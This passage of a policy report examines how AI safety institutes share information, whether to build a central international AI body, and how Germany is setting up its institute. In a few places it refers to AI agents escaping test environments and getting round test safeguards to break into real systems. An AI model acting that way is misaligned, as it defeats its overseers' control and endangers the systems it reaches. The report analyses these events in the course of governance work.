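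| Risk estimates and forecasts | Shared view of coming dangers | Could show criminals which models to steal | Decide case by case |
| Test results, once the model is public | Trust and a common picture of the frontier | Could annoy the developer | Decide case by case |
| Detailed test methods | More institutes can test for dangerous abilities | Could show how to bring out those abilities | Decide case by case |
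| Reports of cyber incidents at developers | Early warning | Reveals weaknesses that thieves could use | Withhold from the full network |
| Test results before release; access to unreleased models | Partners can prepare | Loss of developers' trust; leaks to competitors | Withhold from the full network |
| Model weights and other trade secrets | Little for most partners | Theft of the model | Withhold from the full network |

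The network's published work falls near the top of this table. The network has produced common practices, datasets and comparisons of methods, and the UK and Singapore have made their testing software public. The best-known exchange of results on an unreleased model, in June 2024, involved only the UK and the US.

The proposal is weakest on incident reports. If an AI agent escapes from one developer's test environment, other institutes may be running similar tests that week. They need to know that the escape happened and what to switch off, but not which security flaw the agent used. An institute could send all members a short warning within a day and keep the full report for close allies. Thurnherr allows for less detailed reports of this kind.

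Detailed test methods are also a difficult case, because partners cannot check a result without knowing how the tester got it. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute asks testers to publish enough for others to understand and trust the results. According to UK AISI, the institute favours openness in the post but would withhold test questions about weapons and cyber-attacks, as well as working jailbreaks. Deciding part by part is more practical than making one decision about a whole method, since a tester can publish the number of questions, the settings and the scoring rules while keeping the questions secret.

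### Tiers of membership

A network that treats all its members alike can share only information that it would trust its least secure member to keep secret. Shortly before the launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed tiers of membership in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They also recommended that the network choose urgent topics that suit the institutes' skills and benefit from cooperation, such as a consensus on what developers' safety frameworks should contain.

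Tiers would fit well with Thurnherr's categories. The following version is an illustration of how the two ideas could work together.

| Tier | Who could belong | What they would receive | What they would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full member | Institutes that test models and can protect sensitive material | Detailed methods and early research, under a written agreement | Staff for joint tests; their own results in return |
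| Associate | New institutes still building a laboratory | Software, training and a place in tests of public models | Translations, annotators or new test tasks |
| Observer | Bodies that do not test models, including some from non-members | Published guidance and open workshops | A technical contact who can answer questions |

An observer tier would give China's association and India's institute a place without giving them access to sensitive methods. Associates would know what they had to do to become full members. However, a government may stay away rather than accept a lower rank, and some founding members might be demoted. Tiers also cannot replace bilateral agreements, because the most sensitive information should not go to every full member.

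The network had not announced any tiers by July 2026. Its current work hardly needs them, since nothing in the guide or the joint tests is secret. Tiers would become useful if members began to exchange results on unreleased models.

### Can such a network handle conflict?

Scholars of international law disagreed about such networks long before AI safety institutes existed. Anne-Marie Slaughter's hopeful account, *A New World Order* (2004), describes regulators, judges and other officials who increasingly deal directly with their counterparts abroad, without a treaty or a foreign ministry between them. They exchange information, help each other enforce laws and bring their rules closer together. They cannot compel each other, but they learn from each other and want a good reputation among their peers. In Slaughter's view, such networks can act faster than traditional international organisations,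 and governments keep control because their own officials do the work.

Pierre-Hugues Verdier (2009), in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, replied that this account overlooks whom the officials work for. Regulators answer to their national governments and to domestic interests, and will put these ahead of the network's interests when the two conflict. Verdier studied international networks of banking, securities and competition regulators, and argued that they work well when everyone gains from a common solution, but badly when a rule burdens some countries more than others or when a country can gain by breaking it. Networks have few means of compensating the losers or of monitoring and punishing violations.

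If two AI safety institutes record their tests in the same format, both save time and neither gains by secretly using a different one. But if they agree to advise against releasing any model above a certain level of danger, the country whose company has the most capable model bears most of the burden, and it gains by ignoring the agreement while others respect it.

Slaughter's account fits much of what the network has done. Its members found errors in each other's tests, and Singapore and South Korea then ran a more ambitious test together. The network also survived the change of US administration. The US was not among the listed participants in two of the exercises, but its officials came to Vancouver and hosted the meeting in San Diego. The US was able to do less for a while and then return, whereas it might have left a formal organisation altogether.

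Verdier's account better explains why the guide of July 2026 contains no shared thresholds for severe risks. Governments and companies agreed to develop such thresholds at the Seoul summit in 2024, and CFG expected this to give all the institutes a common deadline in February 2025. Conflicting interests may not be the only reason for the gap, because thresholds are also scientifically difficult. The clearest conflict came in September 2026, when the White House asked two developers to keep new models from the UK institute. The UK was a close ally and its institute coordinated the network, but no network rule protected the institute's access.

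On balance, the record supports Verdier's view of the network's limits and Slaughter's view of its value within those limits. The members have chosen tasks on which their interests mostly align, so their success does not show that they could handle a real conflict of interests. Better evidence would be a member sharing a result that embarrassed one of its own companies, or accepting a common threshold that delayed a domestic model. Whether governments need a treaty body for such decisions is a separate question.

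### How a new institute can take part

The mission statement has no admission procedure, so a newcomer should not wait for formal membership before it starts to cooperate.

1. **Name one technical contact.** This person should be able to answer questions about tests and commit staff time. An institute made up of several organisations needs this most.
2. **Repeat a published test.** The pilot is a good choice, because its model and benchmarks are public and its report explains what went wrong. If the new team's score differs, it should find out why and send the explanation to the UK as coordinator.
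3. **Offer something the members lack.** Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, and other members contributed languages. A newcomer could bring another language, or scenarios from an industry that it knows well.
4. **Budget for human annotators.** A contribution like those in the third exercise means checking 156 tasks for each of two models, or 312 records. At ten minutes each, that takes 52 hours, and twice as long if a second person checks everything.
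5. **Decide what staff may share.** The institute should sort its information by sensitivity and obtain written permission from its ministry before the first exchange. Otherwise its experts will have to refer every question back to the capital.
6. **Run a small test with one partner.** The two institutes should agree in advance on the criteria, the settings and the treatment of unfinished runs, then build their software separately and publish both sets of results. Two institutes can arrange this directly, even if one of them is not a member of the network.

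## A network of institutes or a central international organisation

No member of the International Network can make another member share a model, accept a safety threshold or admit an inspector. Some governments now want an international organisation that could require at least some of these things. States have built such organisations for trade, aviation and nuclear energy, so there is a long record of what they can do and how slowly they start.

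### The call led by Finland and Norway

In September 2026 Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published. The 22 signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, put the number of countries at more than 30 by October.

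The call cites recent cases in which AI systems got round the safeguards on their tests and broke into real systems. Under its proposals, companies would submit to mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. Governments would coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make expertise available in every region. UN member states would build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution", which could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

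Exploring an institution is a small commitment, and the call specifies no host, budget, voting rule or date. Only five of the International Network's ten members were among the first signatories: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, Kenya and Singapore. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that leaders and their aides told the Wall Street Journal they saw the US as reluctant to address the risks. They also report that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had proposed a global "technology stability" body. Carney once chaired the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators without treaty powers, and the similar name suggests he may have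 that kind of body in mind.

The next steps relied on existing bodies. On 9 November Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the declaration, published by the Prime Minister of Canada as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of shared material. They also recognise that the International Network can help make results comparable. Three days later Norway and the UK said they would strengthen cooperation between their AI bodies on testing and security, in a statement that creates no legal obligations (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Norway is thus asking for a new institution while working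 through ordinary cooperation, which makes sense because a treaty would take years.

### What older organisations suggest

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other treaties to weigh one central body against many separate ones. It treats centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy is spread over many agreements. The paper discusses six considerations, but it is about AI in general and was written three years before the first institute, so they may not all fit frontier models well.

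A central body can have more **political power** than a network. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. No organisation had the authority to settle the conflict with climate policy, and governments took almost three decades to amend the treaty. The WTO, by contrast, is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. But an AI organisation would not get such power from its legal form alone. The WTO had American support, and its members wanted to keep access to each other's markets. An AI body would have similar power only if its members controlled something that developers need, such as customers or chips.

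The **efficiency** argument applies better to AI. Hundreds of environmental agreements each have their own meetings, reports and staff, and poorer countries struggle to take part in all of them. AI specialists are even scarcer than environmental diplomats. If five international forums each take four weeks of a specialist's time a year, an institute with 12 people loses almost half of one person's working year.

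A central body is also likely to be **slow to create and hard to change**. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The computing power used to train frontier models would increase more than 30,000-fold in 91 months if it kept growing at its recent rate. Even if growth slows sharply, rules drafted at the start of such a negotiation would be out of date by the end. Cihon and colleagues add that talks on new technologies are hardest when a few states have much more at stake than others and companies know more than governments, and both are true of frontier AI.

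A central organisation may fail to adapt once it exists, as the International Labour Organization did when it struggled to reform its procedures in the 1990s. It also gives lobbyists a single target. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Corporate influence is a serious danger for frontier AI because a few companies hold most of the knowledge. Separate bodies do not remove this danger, since a rich company, unlike a small charity, can send people to every forum. Setting review dates and ending mandates unless members renew them would help more than the choice of structure.

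Treaty makers also have to trade **strict rules against wide participation**. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept legal obligations to a minimum so that the US president could join without Senate approval, but the US later left anyway. The trade-off is easier for frontier models in that only a few countries host the developers, so a strict agreement could start with them. But those countries also have the most to lose from strict rules.

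**Forum shopping** means choosing the organisation most likely to give the desired result. Rich countries moved the debate on intellectual property in trade from a UN body that favoured developing countries to one they preferred, and then to the WTO. Campaigners against landmines also changed forum when talks stalled, and got a treaty. Governments already have a choice of forums for AI. Finland and Norway have turned to the UN and Britain to the G20, while China has its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Chan and Alden, of a think tank at the London School of Economics, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and by China could split standards. A developer could then point to whichever standard was easier to meet.

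History supports both a central organisation and a network as ways to coordinate separate bodies. A central organisation gives everyone the same reference point. But separate bodies can also adjust to one another, as the postwar tariff agreement and many regional trade treaties did before they came together in the WTO, though that took decades and included long periods of inaction.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body would be worse than fragmentation. They recommend monitoring whether existing bodies contradict each other, support each other's work, and fill gaps without being told to. By late 2026 the bodies were supporting each other to some extent, since the Paris declaration builds on the International Network. The clearest gap was verification, which no body provided.

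### Four possible organisations

"An international institution" can mean very different things. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts the possible tasks into four models. Several authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which gives them inside knowledge and an interest in the outcome. The paper predates every national institute, so the two columns on institutes are inferences from the tasks it describes.

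| Proposed body | Precedents | What it would take from institutes | What it would leave to them | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI: assesses the evidence | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Writing a common account of the risks | Tests and original research | Thin science; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization: sets standards, helps states apply them and may check compliance | Aviation, money-laundering and nuclear bodies | The final word on common standards; perhaps checks abroad | Testing models and advising their own regulators | Slow procedures; persuading states to join |
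| Frontier AI Collaborative: develops or buys advanced AI and shares access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the nuclear fuel bank | Very little | Nearly everything, including tests of the shared models | Spreading dangerous technology |
| AI Safety Project: does safety research on a large scale | CERN, the particle physics laboratory | Some basic research, and probably some researchers | Tests connected with national security | Access to models; taking experts from developers |

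The **commission** would change the least for the institutes, because it would review research and leave decisions to governments. One objection is that AI has no body of research on future risks comparable to the 14,000 papers used in the climate panel's recent assessment. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, reports another objection, that almost two decades of international assessments preceded the climate panel. However, the UK institute has already run a scientific report for 30 jurisdictions, which shows that a lighter version can start sooner.

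The **governance organisation** comes closest to the request in the September call. Members could enforce its standards by refusing to import AI from countries that did not meet them, much as states close their airspace to airlines from countries with inadequate safety oversight. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of frontier states or like-minded countries could deal with urgent risks first. As with technical standards, such a group would move faster but risk losing wider acceptance.

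The **collaborative** has attracted new interest from countries that fear dependence. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the US controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. It proposes that mid-sized economies pool computing, talent and data to build their own frontier models. Uppsala University (2026) also presented this idea in August. Ho and colleagues were thinking more of poorer countries, and warned that access alone would not help places without the education and infrastructure to use it. For an institute, the main benefit would be a frontier model that no foreign government could withhold from its testers. But the institute would learn little from it about the American and Chinese models that people in its country use.

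A safety project could give researchers more computing power than any single institute can afford. But developers would have to trust a large international staff with their models, and each added country increases the risk of theft. Research on older or openly available models avoids much of this problem.

The literature review identifies 49 proposals in seven groups. One group, on stabilisation and emergency response, has no separate place among the four models, but it should have one after the incidents of July 2026.

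### Distributed expertise or agreement between the powers

Komaitis supports the call's demands for testing and incident reports but doubts that a central institution is the right next step. Few public bodies can examine a frontier model themselves, so governments depend on evidence from the companies they want to regulate. A new organisation in one city would have the same shortage of experts. Komaitis would first build expertise in many countries and then connect it.

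The model is the internet, which no single organisation runs. One body develops technical standards, regional registries distribute addresses, and ICANN coordinates names and other identifiers. Internet security developed in a similar way. After the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, many countries and companies set up incident-response teams. In 1990 a forum called FIRST began to connect these teams, helping them exchange information without taking over their work.

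For AI, Komaitis wants evaluations in London and Nairobi to be comparable, and vulnerabilities found in one country to become known in others. This would require common standards, secure channels for sensitive information, accreditation of laboratories and controlled access to models. The incident-response teams are a good precedent for most of this, because closing a security hole in one network makes the others safer.

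The comparison with the internet is weakest on access to models. Internet standards spread because anyone could read and use them, whereas a frontier model belongs to one company under one government. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated. More expertise in Nairobi or New Delhi would not have persuaded the White House to let British testers see new models in September 2026. The internet was also more subject to state power than its structure suggests, since ICANN managed core functions under a US government contract until 2016.

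In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, from the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the US and China to join. According to the Paris Peace Forum figures, an agreement between all other countries would cover at most about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, describes a planned international compact based on four principles of oversight. The summary lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and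 a tight timetable among the obstacles.

Komaitis and Krasodomski are partly answering different questions. Other countries can build laboratories, compare tests and warn each other without the United States or China, but they need those two countries' cooperation to verify a limit on the training of frontier models. Control of their own markets gives them some influence over American companies, but not over models that a company uses only in the United States.

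Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggested in March that rapid progress might become politically possible only in a crisis. Events since then partly fit this view. Escaped agents helped to produce a call backed by over 30 countries, but no treaty. Waiting for something worse would be a poor plan, and governments can draft agreements and train staff before they have the will to act.

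### Nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors

The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision get countries to follow common rules in different ways. The agency sends its own inspectors under a treaty, while the committee writes standards that national supervisors apply to their own banks.

The nuclear agency dates from 1957, but its inspection system rests mainly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must accept inspection. Each country declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit the sites, measure the material and compare the results with the country's accounts. They use seals and video recordings to check whether anyone has moved the material between visits. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board can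 report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

This system depended on a shared interest between rivals, since both the US and the Soviet Union wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. It also depended on a reward, the treaty's offer of help with civilian nuclear technology, and on material that inspectors could measure. The agency uses eight kilograms of plutonium as the rough amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Even so, inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

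A similar agency for AI would face a harder task. The treaty does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to accept inspection, but an AI agency would have to inspect mainly the US and China, because the leading developers are there. It could count chips and look for large training runs in data centres, as Ho and colleagues suggest. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as hard to hide today as it was in 1970, but Ho and colleagues also cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, developers could train an equally capable model after four years for a hundredth of the computing cost, so inspectors would have to watch many more sites.

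The Basel Committee has no treaty and no power to punish anyone. Central banks founded it in 1974, after the collapse of the German bank Herstatt caused losses abroad. Its best-known rule, agreed in 1988, required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Each member wrote the rule into its own regulations and supervised its own banks. Since 2012 the committee has also published reviews of whether members' rules match its standards.

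The Basel Committee worked because its members already had legal power over banks at home and could compare them by a single number. Pressure from large markets also helped. In 1987 the US and the UK agreed on a joint capital standard that they could have applied to foreign banks in New York and London, which gave Japan and others good reason to negotiate a common rule. The committee also got a secretariat and a permanent home at the Bank for International Settlements. Its weakness is that a bank can meet the common standard and still be unsafe. Some banks that met the capital rules failed in the financial crisis of 2007–08.

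The International Network resembles the early Basel Committee in some ways, since technical officials meet to agree on measurements. To go further, it would need more members that, like the EU, could enforce a standard. It also lacks a measure as widely accepted as the capital ratio. Still, the Basel route is more realistic for the next few years than the nuclear one, because governments can adopt it one at a time and the arrangement can continue if a country drops out.

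### Sorting the tasks

The table gives the lightest structure that could do each task reliably. "Secretariat" means a small permanent staff that serves the members but cannot overrule them. The placements are judgements based on the cases above.

| Task | Lightest workable structure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare test methods and run joint tests of public models | Network | Every member gains, and nobody gives away secrets |
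| Help new institutes to learn | Network | Pairs of institutes can arrange it themselves |
| Maintain shared tests and a repository of results | Secretariat | Someone has to correct errors and keep formats the same |
| Pass on warnings about incidents at any hour | Secretariat | A warning must not wait for a volunteer to read it |
| Accredit laboratories for sensitive work | Secretariat | Members should not judge themselves |
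| Write regular scientific assessments | Secretariat | Authors need support and distance from governments |
| Apply a common safety threshold | Network, plus national laws | Regulators can enforce at home what they agree abroad |
| Convene states when a model crosses a threshold | Secretariat with an agreed mandate | Otherwise members may argue about whether to meet |
| Guarantee access to unreleased foreign models | Treaty | The developer's government could otherwise block it |
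| Inspect data centres and check limits on training | Treaty | States will not admit foreign inspectors on request |
| Impose penalties on a state that breaks the rules | Treaty | The state must have accepted the penalties in advance |

By this reasoning, the September call would give one institution jobs that need different amounts of power. A secretariat could draft standards and convene states. Verification could begin with voluntary exchanges of evidence, but inspections need a treaty that includes the countries being inspected. If governments insist on one organisation for everything, they will have to finish the hardest negotiation before the easy tasks can begin.

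A secretariat would be cheap by comparison. Twenty specialists at $300,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $6 million a year, or $300,000 per country if 20 countries split the bill equally. Five or six of the staff could keep one person on duty for incident warnings at all hours, though each member would still need someone to answer their calls.

The power to convene states needs the most careful drafting, because a country will usually want to avoid a meeting about a model that one of its own companies built. Members could agree in advance that if two accredited institutes from different countries get the same worrying result, the secretariat must call a meeting within three days. No member could veto the meeting, though each could ignore the meeting's advice. The founding agreement could also end the secretariat's mandate after five years unless the members renew it, so that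 a body designed for the models of 2027 does not continue by default.

A treaty can come before the secretariat has proved itself, but it should start with a narrow subject, such as notification of very large training runs. Notification requires less trust than inspection, and each state could use its own intelligence services to check part of what the others report. The US and China would have to be among the first parties, and neither would accept limits on its own developers without evidence that the other was keeping to the same limits.

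## A worked case: Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute

Germany is the latest country to face these decisions, and by December 2026 had made only some of them. On 8 June its National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided to found an institute, DE-AISI. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, the institute is to analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models, cooperate with similar bodies abroad and develop common standards with them. Die Zeit also mentioned a review of crisis laws in June, but this appears to have been a separate decision of the council, since no later description of the institute's work includes it.

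The decision followed a public debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's Mythos model against the German financial system. The government could not easily judge this because it initially had no access to the model. Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* reports that the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) was in contact with Anthropic.

The government formally announced the institute on 31 August. It started work in Berlin, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). For now it is a "virtual" body that draws on two agencies. According to the business promotion site Invest in Berlin, the BSI handles cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates energy and telecommunications networks, covers safety more broadly. The digital and interior ministries share responsibility. In a second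 phase, the institute is to get more capacity and cover more subjects.

| Decision | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legal powers | Settled: none |
| First-phase structure | Settled: virtual, based on the BSI and the BNetzA |
| First-phase seat | Settled: Berlin |
| Scope | Security and safety of advanced models first; wider later, with unclear limits |
| Permanent legal form | Open |
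| Permanent seat | Open |
| Budget and staff | No published figures |

The open entries are based on the latest public information, from the autumn. In an article updated in October, Pralle and colleagues still described the legal form as undecided.

### A narrow or a broad mandate

Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, proposes a narrow institute in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026). The institute would only produce research and situation reports on frontier models, covering offensive cyber capabilities, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Other bodies would deal with labour law, consumer and data protection, and AI ethics. Bitkom would also keep the institute out of policy on competitiveness and data centres, to make it harder for politicians to use the institute for their own ends.

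Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) have a much broader remit in mind, which Wählisch says would also cover ethics, privacy, human oversight, and the use of AI by employers, healthcare providers, public offices and the police. Three DFKI researchers have also developed a detailed concept for a German institute with colleagues in Oxford and Freiburg and at CISPA, a cybersecurity research centre. One of the three, Kevin Baum, warns against building just another centre. In CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, he calls for "a roof with interfaces" to standards bodies, frontier developers, German industry, science and the authorities.

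Limited staff is a reason to prefer Bitkom's shorter list. If the institute had 40 testers, each of Bitkom's four subjects would get ten. Adding the seven further subjects on Wählisch's list would leave fewer than four testers for each, too few to keep up with a field where methods change within months. Germany also has existing authorities for data protection and workplace safety, whereas Bitkom says the government lacks a detailed picture of what frontier models can do.

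The argument for a broad remit is that most Germans are more likely to encounter AI in a job application or a hospital than in a cyber-attack. Bitkom also has an interest in the outcome. Its more than 2,300 members include nearly all the large global technology companies, which might prefer an institute that does not examine how their products affect workers and patients.

The two positions can be partly combined. The institute could employ testers only for severe risks and give universities and other authorities its tools and methods for the rest. This would preserve Baum's "roof" without spreading a small staff over eleven subjects.

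The government seems to be broadening the institute's remit. The council's decision was mainly about cybersecurity, but the August announcement added assessing the opportunities of advanced models and a duty to pass security findings to business and civil society. Assessing opportunities is the riskier addition, because a ministry that wants good news about German AI could easily use this task to get it. Wählisch fears that the institute could become an extension of industrial policy.

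Leaving the limits open also causes problems now. Pralle and colleagues point out that a developer deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model needs to know whether its scientific partner might later become a regulator. They also ask which models the institute should cover. A definition borrowed from the AI Act would miss a genome language model, which isn't general-purpose but could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. But if the institute treats every specialised model as frontier AI, it will soon have too many to test. It could instead examine a specialised model only when experts can describe how it might cause damage on a national scale.

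### Getting findings past the regulators

Nearly everyone in the German debate wants an institute without regulatory powers, mainly because developers will share more with a body that cannot punish them. The BSI has said the institute will not regulate or supervise the market. But both agencies that form its core have enforcement powers, the BNetzA as the central German authority for the AI Act and the BSI in information security. In a March statement to the Bundestag, the German parliament, BSI (2026) called its cooperation with the BNetzA the core of the law that applies the AI Act in Germany.

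A developer therefore has reason to hesitate before confidentially showing the institute a weakness, because the BNetzA might learn of it and ask the European Commission to use its powers over general-purpose models. The BNetzA may make such a request when it needs help with its own market surveillance. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute give the two agencies only general findings, without confidential information about a particular developer.

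This would protect access but make it harder to answer Wählisch's question of which authority can demand a correction when the institute finds a serious threat. Suppose the institute discovers that an unreleased model can break into the control software of German waterworks. If no authority learns which model has the flaw, none can act. The government has not published a procedure for such cases. The exceptions could be written into the agreement with each developer.

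1. On the same day, the institute tells the developer and the BSI staff who protect critical infrastructure. Those staff may use the information to defend the waterworks but may not give it to colleagues who enforce rules.
2. Within a week, the ministries and the National Security Council receive a short assessment.
3. The BNetzA receives a general description of the danger, without the developer's name.
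4. If the developer offers the model in the EU without fixing the flaw, the institute sends its full report to the EU AI Office, which can then use its legal powers.

Some developers may refuse the fourth step. A new institute should probably still accept access from them, because the first step alone would help the waterworks. It should be stricter about publicity. Wählisch notes that companies can mention government testing in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought the response was adequate. The agreement could let a company cite a test only if the institute may publish a summary of its conclusions.

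During the virtual phase, the agencies also need internal barriers between testing and enforcement. Testers could keep their files on a separate system, and anyone who has tested a company's model should wait at least a year before working on an enforcement case against that company.

### Virtual body, agency or company

The virtual structure let Germany start the institute within three months of the council's decision, using existing staff and offices. It is poorly suited to a permanent testing laboratory, because the testers are split between two agencies, and two ministries have to agree on priorities. Bitkom wants a single ministry in charge and proposes the digital ministry.

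The government could turn the institute into a separate agency or set up a wholly government-owned limited company (GmbH). Pralle and colleagues consider the company a promising option. The work would remain a task of the state, but the organisation doing it would have a private legal form. The entries for an agency in this table are partly inferences from the general rules.

| | Virtual body | Federal agency | Federally owned company |
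|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The BSI and the BNetzA | The agency | The company |
| Pay | Federal scales | Federal scales, unless a law allows more | Negotiable, if a law lifts the ban on better pay |
| Money left at the end of the year | Normally lapses | Normally lapses, unless the budget allows carrying it over | A share carries over, if a law allows it |
| Control | Two ministries, through two agencies | Probably one ministry | The government as sole shareholder |
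| Classified material | Through the agencies' cleared staff | Through its own cleared staff | Needs a legal basis, according to Bitkom |

The model for the company is SPRIND, a federal agency for disruptive innovation that the government set up as a GmbH. SPRIND has had its own law since 2023. Publicly funded bodies in Germany normally may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees, but SPRIND can decide for itself to pay more when it has compelling reasons. It can also manage 30% of its annual federal funding across financial years. An AI safety institute would benefit from both rules, since it competes with developers for staff and cannot know at the start of the year which models it will need to test later.

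Germany's digital minister wants "world-class experts", but they have become expensive. Pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment has risen by 45% since 2023, according to an industry report by the payroll platform Rise, cited by Pralle and colleagues. Bitkom thinks that mission, speed and technical quality will attract people more than money will, but it still asks for pay above the public-sector scales. It proposes first recruiting a technical head with an international reputation, who would then choose the founding team. The British taskforce hired its first leading researchers within eleven weeks, and the prime minister helped to recruit them in person.

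A company does not get these freedoms automatically. Bitkom proposes that the cabinet set up the GmbH quickly, with a law on pay and classified material to follow. If the law is late, the institute will have to make its first job offers at the old salaries, despite its new legal form. A company is not essential either, because the UK institute is part of a government department and still pays more than the rest of the civil service. For Germany, the exemption matters more than the legal form. A company is attractive mainly because Germany could copy the tested text of SPRIND's law, while Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public-law body could get comparable terms.

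A company would not be independent of the government either. As sole shareholder, the government would appoint the executive director, could give instructions and would have extensive rights to information. These powers would help hold the institute accountable, but a minister could also use them to stop an awkward test. The law should therefore forbid instructions about scientific findings and let a Bundestag committee question the director directly. With those clauses and the pay exemption, a GmbH would suit a testing laboratory better than the other two forms, but without them the government might as well create an ordinary agency.

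### Berlin and its rivals

Regions lobbied more over the institute's location than over its mandate. Munich, Darmstadt, Dresden and Saarbrücken all had advocates, and in Bonn the institute would have been beside the BSI's headquarters. The state of Saarland made the most concrete offer, which included paying the rent temporarily. Its capital, Saarbrücken, has the DFKI, CISPA, two Max Planck Institutes and branch offices of both agencies.

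The government chose Berlin for the first phase to keep the institute close to the ministries. Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin for the second phase too, since the institute will often have to advise at short notice and discuss secret material. They compare the institute with the foreign intelligence service, which moved its headquarters from Pullach in Bavaria to Berlin for similar reasons. It may also be easier to recruit foreign specialists in Berlin.

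Saarland's bid is partly regional policy, which is legitimate, but splitting a small institute across sites would slow it down. Research contracts would be a better way to use Saarbrücken's strengths. CISPA, for example, could study attacks on safeguards in public models while the sensitive tests stay in one secure building in Berlin.

### What Germany could add abroad

Germany's institute does not have to repeat the EU AI Office's work. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the Union's market, while each member state remains responsible for its own national security. If a model made it easier to sabotage one type of German power station, the AI Office might not treat this as a systemic risk, but the German government would need to know at once.

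Germany's institute could contribute most by meeting national needs that its partners' work doesn't cover. The UK institute has a large programme of general frontier tests, and France has a laboratory with long experience of measurement. Germany could build realistic tests around the control systems of factories, power grids and chemical plants, using the BSI's knowledge of how attackers get into them. German manufacturers sell such systems abroad, so the results would interest other governments too. The institute could also test safeguards in German, which was not among the ten languages in the International Network's first multilingual exercise.

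The digital ministry says technical exchanges with France, the UK and the AI Office are under way. AI & Data Summit's *Building a German AI Security Institute* (2026), the programme of a Berlin conference in September, listed speakers from the BSI, the BNetzA and the UK institute on one panel. Germany also plans to join the network of institutes, and Bitkom wants it to build on British and American test methods and contribute to ISO standards.

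Until it has its own laboratory, Germany depends on what these partners are willing to share. Britain's loss of access in September 2026 showed that a partner may suddenly have less to share. A German institute with its own tests would have something to exchange and could check a foreign result before ministers act on it.

### How large should it be?

The government has not published a budget for the institute. On 1 September the IT company Fame Systems reported in *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) that the two ministries had not answered a question about money and posts. According to Bitkom's *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026), the draft federal budget would raise the BSI's spending on its specialist tasks by €58.4 million, to €153.7 million, and its purchases of IT equipment and software by €50.6 million, to €93.9 million.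 Neither item mentions the institute, so parliament could not tell how much of the money, if any, would pay for it.

The American budget provides a lower reference point and the British budget an upper one. The staff numbers below are rough estimates that assume 30% of the money is spent on computing and secure premises and that each employee costs €250,000 a year, including overheads.

| Reference point | Annual budget | Staff it could pay for |
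|---|---|---|
| US centre | About €9 million | 25 |
| Bitkom's proposal, first two years | €50 million | 140 |
| Lowest German proposal cited by Pralle and colleagues | €60 million | About 170 |
| Bitkom's proposal, later years | At least €75 million | 210 |
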